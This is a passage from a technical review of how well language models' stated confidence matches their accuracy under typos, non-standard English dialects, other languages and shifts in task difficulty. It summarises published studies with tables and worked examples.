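Mathematics as a subject doesn't seem to be the reason. The French results cover 160 maths questions with typos. Averaged over the six models, the strong version lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on these questions, compared with 2.5 points on the other six tests, and ECE on the maths questions fell by 0.3 points. These figures are calculated from the published results. They give no sign that maths is more sensitive to typos than other subjects, though 160 questions are too few to show that it is less sensitive.

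The form of the task could matter more. The French maths questions list four options, and the models answer at once. On a GSM8K problem, the model has to work through several steps and produce a number itself, so one misread word can make the later steps wrong. That would make accuracy more fragile on GSM8K, but it doesn't explain the confidence either.

### What the likelihood of a final answer measures

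This leaves the measure itself. Suppose a model reads a question q, writes some reasoning r and then gives an answer a. Its overall probability of giving that answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

A tester who reads the probability of the final answer gets only the last factor, P(a | q, r), for the one piece of reasoning the model happened to write. This factor is close to 1 once the reasoning has named an answer. It measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning is right or whether the model would reason the same way again.

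In an invented example, the model's reasoning leads to 42, the correct answer, in 90 percent of attempts on the clean question. On the misspelled question, it leads to 42 in 60 percent of attempts and to 36 in the other 40 percent. The model assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever number its reasoning reached when it writes the answer.

| | Clean | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.89 | 0.59 |
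| Likelihood of the final answer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Expected share of samples that answer 42 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

All the uncertainty is in the choice of reasoning. Sampling agreement measures this uncertainty because each sample uses new reasoning, while the likelihood of the final answer leaves it out.

Zhang and colleagues report a model's answers to a problem in which someone buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase the value of the house by 150 percent. The model calculated a profit of $65,000, with a likelihood of 0.95. Five attempts produced four different answers, from a loss of $10,000 to a profit of $195,000. The only misspelling in the problem as printed is "Jsh", presumably for "Josh", which probably didn't cause the disagreement. The attempts differ on what the 150 percent refers to. But the example shows that a model can assign a likelihood of 0.95 to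 an answer it would probably not repeat.

If the measure is the problem, a different measure should do better with the same model on the same damaged questions. Zhang and colleagues report five measures for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, in addition to their own correction method. One of the five, semantic entropy, is based on how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Confidence measure, 30% of words changed | ECE | AUROC |
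|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of five samples | 36.8 | 0.57 |
| Likelihood of the final answer | 35.8 | 0.58 |
| Number stated after criticising its own answer | 31.6 | 0.61 |
| Average certainty over all the tokens it wrote | 24.9 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among five samples | 14.1 | 0.81 |

Average certainty and sampling agreement both did better than the likelihood, and both use more of the model's reasoning. Average certainty includes the reasoning tokens as well as the answer tokens, and sampling agreement compares five separate attempts. Semantic entropy also uses five samples but did slightly worse than the likelihood. It groups answers with similar text, so it may have treated different numbers as the same answer. Sampling agreement and the likelihood are not perfectly comparable, because sampling agreement rates the most common of the five answers, while the likelihood rates the first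 one.

Yadav and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring confidence in the same answers both ways. Using agreement with ten extra samples as the confidence score reduced LLaDA's ECE on damaged problems from 61.0 to 11.7 points and raised AUROC from 0.575 to 0.842. Much of the overconfidence on misspelled problems therefore depends on which confidence measure the tester uses.

Evidence from outside maths also supports this. In Al Nazi and colleagues' experiment with replaced video, audio and text, Qwen3o-Instruct's confidence fell when it answered directly, but not when it reasoned first. The effect may vary in strength between models, since Müller and colleagues found that some reasoning models keep their probabilities spread over several options.

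Yadav and colleagues propose a related explanation for LLaDA. They suggest that the model silently repairs a damaged problem into a coherent one and solves that, so its confidence reflects how consistent the solution is rather than how well it fits what the user meant. To test this, they had the model rewrite each damaged problem it had confidently got wrong, then solve the rewritten version. It repeated its original error in 27 percent of cases, found the correct answer in 23 percent, and gave a new answer in the other half. A stable misreading can therefore account for only some of the errors.

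No study here changes one factor at a time, so it is still an inference that the choice of confidence measure matters most. To separate the factors, a tester could give one reasoning model the same maths problems with ordinary keyboard slips in 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the words, leaving the numbers unchanged. At each level, the tester would record the model's confidence when it answers directly, the likelihood of its final answer after reasoning, and the agreement among several samples. If accuracy and agreement fall together while the likelihood stays flat, the choice of measure matters more. If all three measures follow accuracy up to 10 percent but no longer do at 30, the strength of the noise matters more.

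## Does calibration hold across dialects and languages?

Models answer fewer questions correctly when the questions are in a non-standard dialect of English. Almost nothing is known about whether their confidence falls by the same amount, because hardly any studies have recorded both confidence and accuracy on the same questions. Calibration across languages is better studied. Some models are far worse calibrated outside English, while others are about equally well calibrated in every language tested.

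### How much accuracy falls in other English dialects

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote three tests in six dialects: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google users), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). They used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammar rules from a database of spoken English. In African American English, for example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". They rewrote only the questions and left the answer options and any accompanying passages unchanged.

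The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dialect | Mistral 7B: BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU | GPT-4o-mini: BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| African American | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Indian | −4.2 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −2.3 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| Singaporean | −5.6 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

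The table leaves out Appalachian and Chicano English. The rules changed far fewer questions in those dialects, so the published figures are based on quite different sets of questions.

These losses are much smaller than the "up to 20%" in the paper's abstract. That figure covers only questions that a model answered correctly in standard English, so it leaves out questions that the model got right only in dialect. Gemma-2B lost 21.6 percent of its correct MMLU answers in Singaporean English, but its overall accuracy was 34.1 percent in both versions, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. That accuracy is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses.

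Speakers may not write questions the way Multi-VALUE rewrites them. Multi-VALUE applies its rules with fixed probabilities and uses uncommon rules more often than speakers do, to make the test harder. The database also describes speech, and people may write an exam question differently from how they would say it. The real losses could still be larger, since Pan and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy fell further on text that people had written in African American English than on Multi-VALUE's version.

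Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o do the rewriting for *EnDive*, giving it three examples of each dialect to imitate. Native speakers rated a sample of the rewrites at 6 or more out of 7 for faithfulness and fluency. Gupta and colleagues then discarded rewrites that were too similar to the original. The table shows DeepSeek-V3's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Standard English | African American English |
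|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 91.9 | 90.1 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 90.3 | 84.1 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 88.4 | 51.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 74.3 | 86.5 |

Dialect probably doesn't explain the results in the last two rows. Accuracy on the pronoun test fell to between 50 and 54 percent in all five dialects, so the rewriting may have damaged the questions, perhaps by changing the pronouns. The 12-point gain in programming is also unlikely to be an effect of dialect.

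*Disparities in LLM Accuracy and Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 8 to 14 points lower on groups of MMLU subjects when the questions were in African American English. A language model rewrote the questions here too. When they were turned back into standard English, 93.7 percent still had the same meaning, so changes in the meaning of the others could explain part of the drop. The paper's example of a rewritten prompt begins "Yo, I'm kinda stuck", which changes the tone as well as the grammar.

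### Signs that confidence changes too

The same paper includes indirect evidence about confidence, from a test in which seven models each answered 100 questions ten times in both dialects. For GPT-4, the entropy of the answers, a measure of how much they vary, rose from 0.54 in standard English to 0.90 in African American English, while accuracy fell from 88 to 76 percent. The other six models showed the same pattern. Agreement among sampled answers would therefore probably fall when accuracy does, as it should. But entropy and accuracy are on different scales, so these figures don't establish whether agreement would fall enough to match the drop in accuracy.

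When the question was in African American English, the models' explanations also contained fewer words expressing certainty and more tentative ones. Again, this is the direction we would expect if confidence fell along with accuracy, but *Disparities in LLM Accuracy and Reasoning* doesn't compare the wording of correct and wrong answers, so it doesn't measure calibration.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring confidence directly. It had models rate the writers of paired tweets on personal traits and used the log-probabilities of the ratings as confidence. When Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 rated each tweet separately, their confidence was mostly similar for the two dialects. But trait ratings have no correct answers, so this confidence can't be compared with accuracy.

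### Tests that ask which dialect a text is in

Ibrahim and Zaki measured calibration on dialect text. Before collecting their data, they registered a prediction that Jev, the commercial decision model, would be worse calibrated on Indian English than on similar tasks, but it was better calibrated. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.063 on 266 Indian English items, compared with a median of 0.157 on the seven other tasks with short texts. A perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would score about 0.07 on so few items through chance alone, so chance could account for all of Jev's measured error.

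However, Jev's task was to label features of Indian English, not to answer questions asked in it. A model can recognize a grammatical construction well and still be poorly calibrated on a medical question that contains it. Ibrahim and Zaki also warn that one test on one dialect is not enough to certify fairness.

The predicted failure did occur in the three frontier Claude models, which had the best median calibration over all the evaluation tasks.

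| Model | Accuracy, Indian English | ECE, Indian English | Median ECE, all evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.711 | 0.063 | 0.157 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.447 | 0.272 | 0.066 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.365 | 0.280 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.436 | 0.265 | 0.075 |

The accuracy gap between Jev and the Claude models may have little to do with understanding dialect. An untrained model got 44 percent of the items right with a macro-F1 of 0.027. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, so a model that always chose one very common label would get scores like these. The Claude models' accuracy was at least 26 points lower than Jev's, but their macro-F1 was 0.52 to 0.58, not far below Jev's 0.64. They probably did well on the rare labels but didn't choose the common one often enough.

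Verdict-0.15B, a small open decision model, had an accuracy of 2 percent on this task, but its ECE was only 0.086 because its confidence was also low.

*Evaluating Calibration of Arabic Pre-trained Language Models on Dialectal Text* (Al-Laith and Kebdani, 2025) tested eight small classifiers that name the country an Arabic text comes from. On 15,400 human-labelled texts in 14 dialects, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.02 to 0.45. The texts came from the training and development sets of a 2023 competition, so some of the classifiers may have been trained or tuned on them.

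Al-Laith and Kebdani's second data set can't test calibration. It has no human labels, and they kept only texts on which all eight classifiers agreed, then counted the shared answer as correct. Every classifier therefore has 100 percent accuracy, and its ECE is 1 minus its mean confidence. The worst ECE, 0.44, reflects only one classifier's mean confidence of 0.56.

### Confidence in other languages

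Researchers know more about calibration across languages than across dialects because human translations of large tests exist. *Beyond the Final Layer* compares eight model families on MMLU in English and 14 other languages, with expected calibration error (ECE) given here in percentage points.

| Model | ECE, English | Average ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | Average AUROC, other languages |
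|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Seven of the eight models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in English than in other languages. The gap was 1.6 points for Qwen3, whose training text covered 119 languages, and 5.5 points for Qwen2.5, whose training text covered 29. Training on more languages may have narrowed the gap, though the two models also differ in other ways. Even Qwen3's confidence was clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones outside English.

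Aya was overconfident in every language, including English, while LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English. Some of LLaMA3's underconfidence may come from how the researchers measured confidence. In Korean, its accuracy was 42.5 percent and its ECE was 30.9 points. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was the difference, 11.6 percent. If the probabilities had been rescaled to add up to 100 percent across the four options, the highest would have been at least 25 percent, so the researchers probably used the raw probability of the answer letter, which is lower. According to the paper, the gap between English and other languages remains under other scoring methods, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

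A language model passes text through a stack of layers and normally computes probabilities only from the last one. The researchers applied the same computation to earlier layers and recorded the probability each one gave to the model's eventual answer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In many other languages, it was best slightly earlier (from layer 24 onwards in LLaMA3, which has 32 layers) and then got worse.

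They suggest that the late-middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and that training on mostly English text tunes the last layers to English. This is plausible, but ECE alone can't confirm it. An earlier layer's confidence might better separate right answers from wrong ones, or its average might just be closer to the model's accuracy. Comparing AUROC between layers would help distinguish these two possibilities.

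In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had models answer 7,494 MMLU questions in five languages and express their confidence with phrases such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure". Annotators rated how strong the phrases were. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11 percent of the time in English and 18 percent of the time in Mandarin.

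Users see a larger difference than these percentages suggest, because GPT-4o used strong wording for 80 percent of its answers in Mandarin and only 42 percent in English. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that about 14 percent of all Mandarin answers were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 5 percent in English. GPT-4o was also less accurate in Mandarin, at 76 percent compared with 81 percent, so its wording should have been more cautious than in English.

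Part of this reflects how people speak. Mandarin speakers use strong phrases more often than English speakers, so a strong phrase may signal less certainty in Mandarin. Japanese speakers hedge more, and so did GPT-4o in Japanese. But Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging.

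### Language or subject?

A model may look badly calibrated in a language just because it faced harder questions there. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) avoids this by using the same 400 questions in each of 26 European languages. It tests decision models that Imam's company trained for these languages. For the largest model, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages, and chance alone would produce about 0.014. Subtracting the variances leaves a real spread of about 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

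On the full test suite, by contrast, some languages had an ECE as high as 0.067, mostly because the tasks differed between languages. Only the Nordic languages had the grammar questions, on which the model was underconfident, and it was overconfident on a Norwegian quiz. Imam's result covers only languages the models were trained for, so it doesn't contradict the large gaps in LLaMA3.

Questions about local culture make it even harder to separate the effects of language and subject. On questions written natively in several languages, *MSQA* (2026) reports that most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they stated more than 90 percent confidence. Even GPT-5.2, which the paper calls reasonably calibrated, had an ECE of 34 points. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separated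 the two factors by comparing topics that have Wikipedia pages in many languages with topics that have a page in only one. Calibration was significantly worse on the local topics. Translating the questions into English also helped less on these topics, which suggests that missing knowledge was a bigger problem than the language.

### Calibration within groups

A model can be perfectly calibrated across all its users combined but miscalibrated for each dialect they speak. Suppose speakers of two dialects each ask 1,000 questions, and the model gives every answer 70% confidence. If it answers 800 questions correctly in the first dialect and 600 in the second, its overall accuracy is 70%, which matches its confidence, but it is underconfident in the first dialect and overconfident in the second.

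| Confidence | Dialect 1: correct | Dialect 2: correct | Everyone: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 475 of 500 (95%) | 425 of 500 (85%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| 0.60 | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

The model is underconfident by an average of 0.075 for dialect 1 and overconfident by the same amount for dialect 2, so the ECE within each dialect is 0.075, even though the last column shows perfect calibration, with an ECE of 0. If software accepts every answer with a confidence of 0.90, speakers of dialect 2 get three times as many wrong answers as speakers of dialect 1.

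Calibration within groups is the stricter requirement that

P(a = 1 | c, g) = c for every confidence c and every group g.

Imam's largest model had an expected calibration error of 0.016 when all the answers were pooled, but 0.035 when the error was calculated separately for each source of questions and then averaged. The pooled figure was lower because overconfidence on some sources offset underconfidence on others.

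The problem is easiest to miss when a group is small. If dialect speakers ask a share w of the questions, the overall gap is

overall gap = w · (gap for dialect speakers) + (1 − w) · (gap for everyone else).

If dialect speakers have a weight of w = 0.1 in the average, a model that is overconfident by 0.18 for them and underconfident by 0.02 for everyone else has no overall gap. If the model is perfectly calibrated for everyone else, the overall gap is only 0.018, which few testers would worry about.

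### What a paired dialect test would need

Isolating the effect of dialect requires asking a model the same questions in each dialect, but no published calibration test seems to have done this.

Speakers of the dialect should write the new versions, and other speakers should check that the answer hasn't changed. The test also needs a control for the effects of rewriting. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) translates each post into standard English and then back into African American English. Among posts whose original and back-translation got the same sentiment label, 13 to 48 percent, depending on the model, got a different label in standard English. Translation noise explained only a small part of the disagreement between dialects. A calibration test could use the same control, along with a paraphrase in standard English to show how much any rewording affects the results.

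For answers in different dialects, *The Dialect Tax* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions a model gets right only in one version with the number it gets right only in the other. That is a good test for accuracy, but it ignores confidence. The quantity of interest is the change in the mean gap:

D = (C_dialect − C_standard) − (A_dialect − A_standard)

where C is mean confidence and A is accuracy. If accuracy falls by 2.3 points, as GPT-4o-mini's did on MMLU in African American English, and confidence falls by 1 point, then D is +1.3 points and the model has become more overconfident.

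Pan and colleagues' results show roughly how many questions this would take. In that comparison, GPT-4o-mini went from right to wrong on about 5.5 percent of questions and from wrong to right on about 3.2 percent, a total of 8.7 percent. At that rate, the test would need about 1,700 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a D of 2 points, or somewhat more because confidence varies too. They already have more than 11,000 pairs for that dialect, and two of their three models are open, so a first version of the test would only require saving the option probabilities as well as the answers.

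## Does calibration survive a change of subject, task or difficulty?

Calibration often doesn't survive these changes. A model that is calibrated on one set of questions tends to be overconfident on harder ones and underconfident on easier ones, because its confidence changes less than its accuracy. There are exceptions, but good calibration on the original questions isn't enough to predict them.

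### Early studies of shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of getting confidence from a classifier under distribution shift. Its main image tests used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number fitted on undistorted images, worked well for mild distortion, but ECE rose significantly as the distortion increased. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Larger single networks did no better than the originals under medium or heavy distortion.

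*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two early pretrained language models, including on text from outside their training domain. According to *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), the study found that RoBERTa was better calibrated than BERT, and that calibration improved with temperature scaling and with label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty. HELM (2022), a broad evaluation of language models, covered calibration, typos and dialect.

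Current models answer questions on almost any subject, so it is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar to them. Recent studies instead mostly compare the models' calibration across difficulty levels, tasks and question sets.

### Why calibration on average is not enough

The simplest kind of shift changes the mix of inputs but not the relation between an input and its correct answer. This is called covariate shift. Let π(x) be the model's chance of answering input x correctly, and c(x) its confidence. There are two ways to be calibrated:

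- For every input: c(x) = π(x) for each x.
- On average: among the inputs with confidence c, the average of π(x) is c.

A model that is calibrated for every input stays calibrated however the mix of inputs changes. A model that is calibrated only on average may not, because the inputs with confidence 0.7 may include some it nearly always gets right and others it often gets wrong, and a new mix can change their proportions.

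Suppose a model correctly answers 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones, and half the questions in a test are easy. Its confidence depends on how well it can tell the two types apart.

- If it always recognizes the type, it gives easy questions 0.90 and hard ones 0.50.
- If it recognizes the type 75 percent of the time, the questions that look easy to it are a mixture. It gets 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80 of them right, and 0.60 of those that look hard, so it gives 0.80 and 0.60.
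- If it can't tell the types apart, it gives every question 0.70.

All three versions are perfectly calibrated on this test, provided that misjudging the type does not affect the answer. The next table shows their mean confidence when the share of easy questions changes.

| Share of easy questions | Accuracy | Always recognizes the type | Recognizes it 75% of the time | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
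| 80% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 50% (original test) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Only the first version stays calibrated. ECE on the original test is zero for all three, so it doesn't reveal this difference. Their Brier scores differ (0.17, 0.20 and 0.21) because the Brier score also depends on how well each version separates easy questions from hard ones.

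This theory's guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a model that is right about every kind of input in the original test can still be wrong about inputs unlike any of them. The distorted images were an example of covariate shift, since blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label, but the classifiers' calibration still failed.

The relation between input and answer can also change. After an election, the question "Who is the prime minister?" may have a new correct answer. A model with no information about the election gives the same answer as before, with the same confidence. Suppose changes like this reduce accuracy on the easy questions from 0.90 to 0.60. On the original mix, even the version that always recognizes the type still has a mean confidence of 0.70, but its accuracy is now 0.55.

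A tester can predict the effect of a new mix of questions by reweighting old results. If accuracy was 0.90 on easy questions and 0.50 on the rest, a mix with 20 percent easy questions should give an accuracy of 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.58. But to detect a change in the answers themselves, the tester needs newly labelled questions or other outside information.

### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

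Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six question sets. They preregistered the study, publishing their planned analyses in advance. The table shows percentages averaged over the 11 models for the four ordinary question sets, calculated from the published results.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean gap |
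|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96 | 91 | −5 |
| SAT (reading comprehension) | 94 | 82 | −12 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82 | 92 | +10 |
| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 59 | 84 | +25 |

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and have known since the 1970s that people show it too. The effect makes a model's overall gap between confidence and accuracy hard to interpret. Michael and colleagues report a mean confidence of 88 percent and an accuracy of 79 percent across their question sets, but the same models would have looked underconfident if those sets had included more tests like SciQ and the SAT.

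Difficulty also depends on the model. Four of the models solved 95 to 97 percent of the logic puzzles, and their mean confidence was 94 percent. The other seven solved 37 percent of the same puzzles on average, but their mean confidence was 78 percent, so they were overconfident by 41 points.

The tests differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues asked for one confidence number on BoolQ but for a probability for every option on the other three sets, which may lead a model to spread its confidence across the options. They also kept only the questions that every model answered in a readable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

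### Varying difficulty within one task

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. The prompt gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider range makes the same question easier.

US life tables give the true probability for any guess. Let S_i be the chance that this person lives to age i, and q_i the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a guess k and a range of r years either way,

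P(within r years) = Σ S_i · q_i, summed from i = k − r to i = k + r.

Accuracy is therefore a computed probability, free of the sampling noise that affects other tests.

| Range | Mean confidence | Actual probability | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |

The models are overconfident in the first row and underconfident in the second, because accuracy rises by 82.4 points between them while confidence rises by only 46.3. A general tendency to be too confident would not explain both rows. The slope of accuracy against confidence is 1.8, so confidence rises only about 56 percent as much as it should. This happens even though the prompt stated the range, so the models did not have to work out which questions were hard.

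The models differed greatly in how much their confidence responded to difficulty. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct, then measure how much overconfidence rises for each point of difficulty, written here as h. Most models' guesses were close to the best possible, so their accuracy fell by about 1 point for each point of difficulty. For overconfidence to rise by h, confidence must fall by 1 − h, so the slope of accuracy against confidence is about 1/(1 − h).

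| Model | Actual probability | Mean confidence | h | Approximate slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 | 7.9 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 | Confidence almost constant |

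These six models guessed about equally well, but Claude Haiku 3 gave nearly the same confidence whether the range was narrow or wide. The average h was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the other six.

The reasoning models may have done well partly because they had memorized the life tables. A language model judge flagged strong signs of this in 71 percent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it flagged them in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers, and that model also had a low h, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

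### How much is a regression effect?

Michael and colleagues regard regression to the mean as the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. It can arise purely as an artefact or from a real limit on the model's knowledge, and the two need to be separated.

The artefact appears when testers use a model's own results to decide which tests were hard. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and has a 70 percent chance of getting any question right. On tests of 20 questions, its scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lower-scoring half of the tests will average about 0.62 and the higher-scoring half about 0.78. The model will seem overconfident by 0.08 on the "hard" tests and underconfident by 0.08 on the "easy" ones, although all the tests were equally hard.

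A model that can't fully tell which questions are hard can be calibrated on a mixed test but miscalibrated on the hard and easy questions separately. In the earlier example, the version that recognizes the question type 75 percent of the time has a mean confidence of 0.65 on hard questions, where its accuracy is 0.50, and 0.75 on easy ones, where its accuracy is 0.90. This is a strong hard-easy effect, with a slope of 4, even though the model is perfectly calibrated on the mixed test. Its confidence stays near the middle because that best reflects its uncertainty about the question type. Spreading its confidences further apart would make it miscalibrated on the original mix.

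LifeEval rules out the artefact, because the range sets the difficulty and the life tables set the accuracy. The prompt gives all the relevant facts, so there should also be little uncertainty about difficulty. Random noise in the stated numbers would mostly average out, except near 0 and 1, where it can only push confidence towards the middle. This may explain part of the excess at 9.6 percent. But DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no hard-easy effect on the same questions, so most of the effect in models such as Claude Haiku 3 looks like a failure to adjust confidence to difficulty.

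### Which signals follow difficulty?

Most prompts don't state how difficult the question is, so difficulty has to be inferred from the model's behaviour. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined a maths problem's difficulty as the share of other models that get it wrong. They tested how well several signals from a single model ranked problems by difficulty, using 500 problems from each of two collections, HARP and E2H-AMC.

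| Signal | Rank correlation with difficulty: E2H-AMC | HARP | Only problems the model solved (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between answers to seven rewordings | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy of sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average entropy of the token probabilities | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Signals that compare several answers tracked difficulty about twice as well as token probabilities did. This fits the finding that sampling agreement stayed better calibrated than answer likelihoods on misspelled maths problems. The last column suggests that these signals detect more than the model's errors, because they also distinguish between problems it solved.

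A rank correlation doesn't show whether confidence falls by the right amount, though. Bao and colleagues also count an unreadable answer as a disagreement, so an easy problem can look hard just because a model handles one layout badly.

Asking the model to rate a problem's difficulty may not help much. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring in the problems. Without one, they solved only 67 percent of the quarter of problems they had rated easiest. With one, they solved 49 percent, and accuracy fell more on these problems than on the rest.

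### The same confidence on different tasks

A median calibration score can hide a complete failure on one task. In Ibrahim and Zaki's text-labelling study, Claude Opus 5 and Jev had median ECEs of 0.066 and 0.157, but their calibration varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE | Claude Opus 5's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of figurative language | 0.864 | 0.039 | 0.066 |
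| Misinformation in headlines | 0.800 | 0.108 | 0.035 |
| Political leaning of a news article | 0.649 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| Political leaning of a short text | 0.633 | 0.124 | 0.135 |
| Empathy in peer-support dialogues | 0.371 | 0.538 | 0.514 |

On the empathy task, Jev gave 78 percent of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 38 percent of those were correct. With three possible labels, random guessing would get about a third right. The other two frontier Claude models did no better, with ECEs of 0.518 and 0.532, so the failure isn't specific to decision models.

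The dialogues contain the information needed to predict the empathy labels, since RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.716 after training on examples from this task. None of the models that Ibrahim and Zaki ran exceeded 0.36. Without that training, the models probably apply the labels differently from the annotators. As in the prime minister example, they are confident about a relation between input and answer that doesn't hold for this test.

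The same confidence threshold can therefore correspond to very different accuracy on different tasks. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, its accuracy was 97.5 percent on figurative language, 64 percent on judging who holds power in a conversation, and 61 percent on predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence on a small labelled sample for each new concept.

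On tasks where people disagree about the answer, a model can look calibrated against majority labels even though its confidence doesn't reflect how much people disagree. If 60 of 100 annotators choose a label, the usual score treats it as fully correct. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested small language models on sentence pairs that each had 100 human judgements. Matching the full spread of those judgements took temperatures about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as those fitted on single labels, which means much less confident predictions.

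### Confidence phrases change their meaning

Words such as "probably" have the same problem as numerical thresholds. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, had seven models answer questions from seven data sets and express their confidence in phrases. They define a phrase's confidence as the share of answers containing it that are correct. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times on the StrategyQA data set and was right 20 times, so the phrase's confidence on that data set was 65 percent.

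Averaged over the models, the correlation between the phrases' confidence and accuracy on the data set was 0.76. This is a bad sign, although a high correlation between confidence and accuracy is usually good, because it means that the same words stand for a lower chance of being right when the questions are harder. If "fairly certain" had a stable meaning, answers containing it would be right equally often on every data set, the model would use the phrase less on hard ones, and the correlation would be close to zero.

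Even the order of the phrases changed between data sets. The rank correlation averaged only 0.21, so a phrase that signalled more certainty than another on one data set often signalled less on the next. Liu and colleagues found the same average when they reduced noise by using only phrases that occurred at least 100 times. The accuracy of a phrase that occurs ten times can have a standard error of 16 points.

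Using the phrase accuracies from one data set to predict accuracy on the same data set gave an average ECE of 8.2 points. Using them on other data sets raised the average to 17.7, slightly worse than the 16.6 for confidence stated as a number. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest ECE across data sets, at 11.8 and 10.4 points.

### Does training for calibration carry over?

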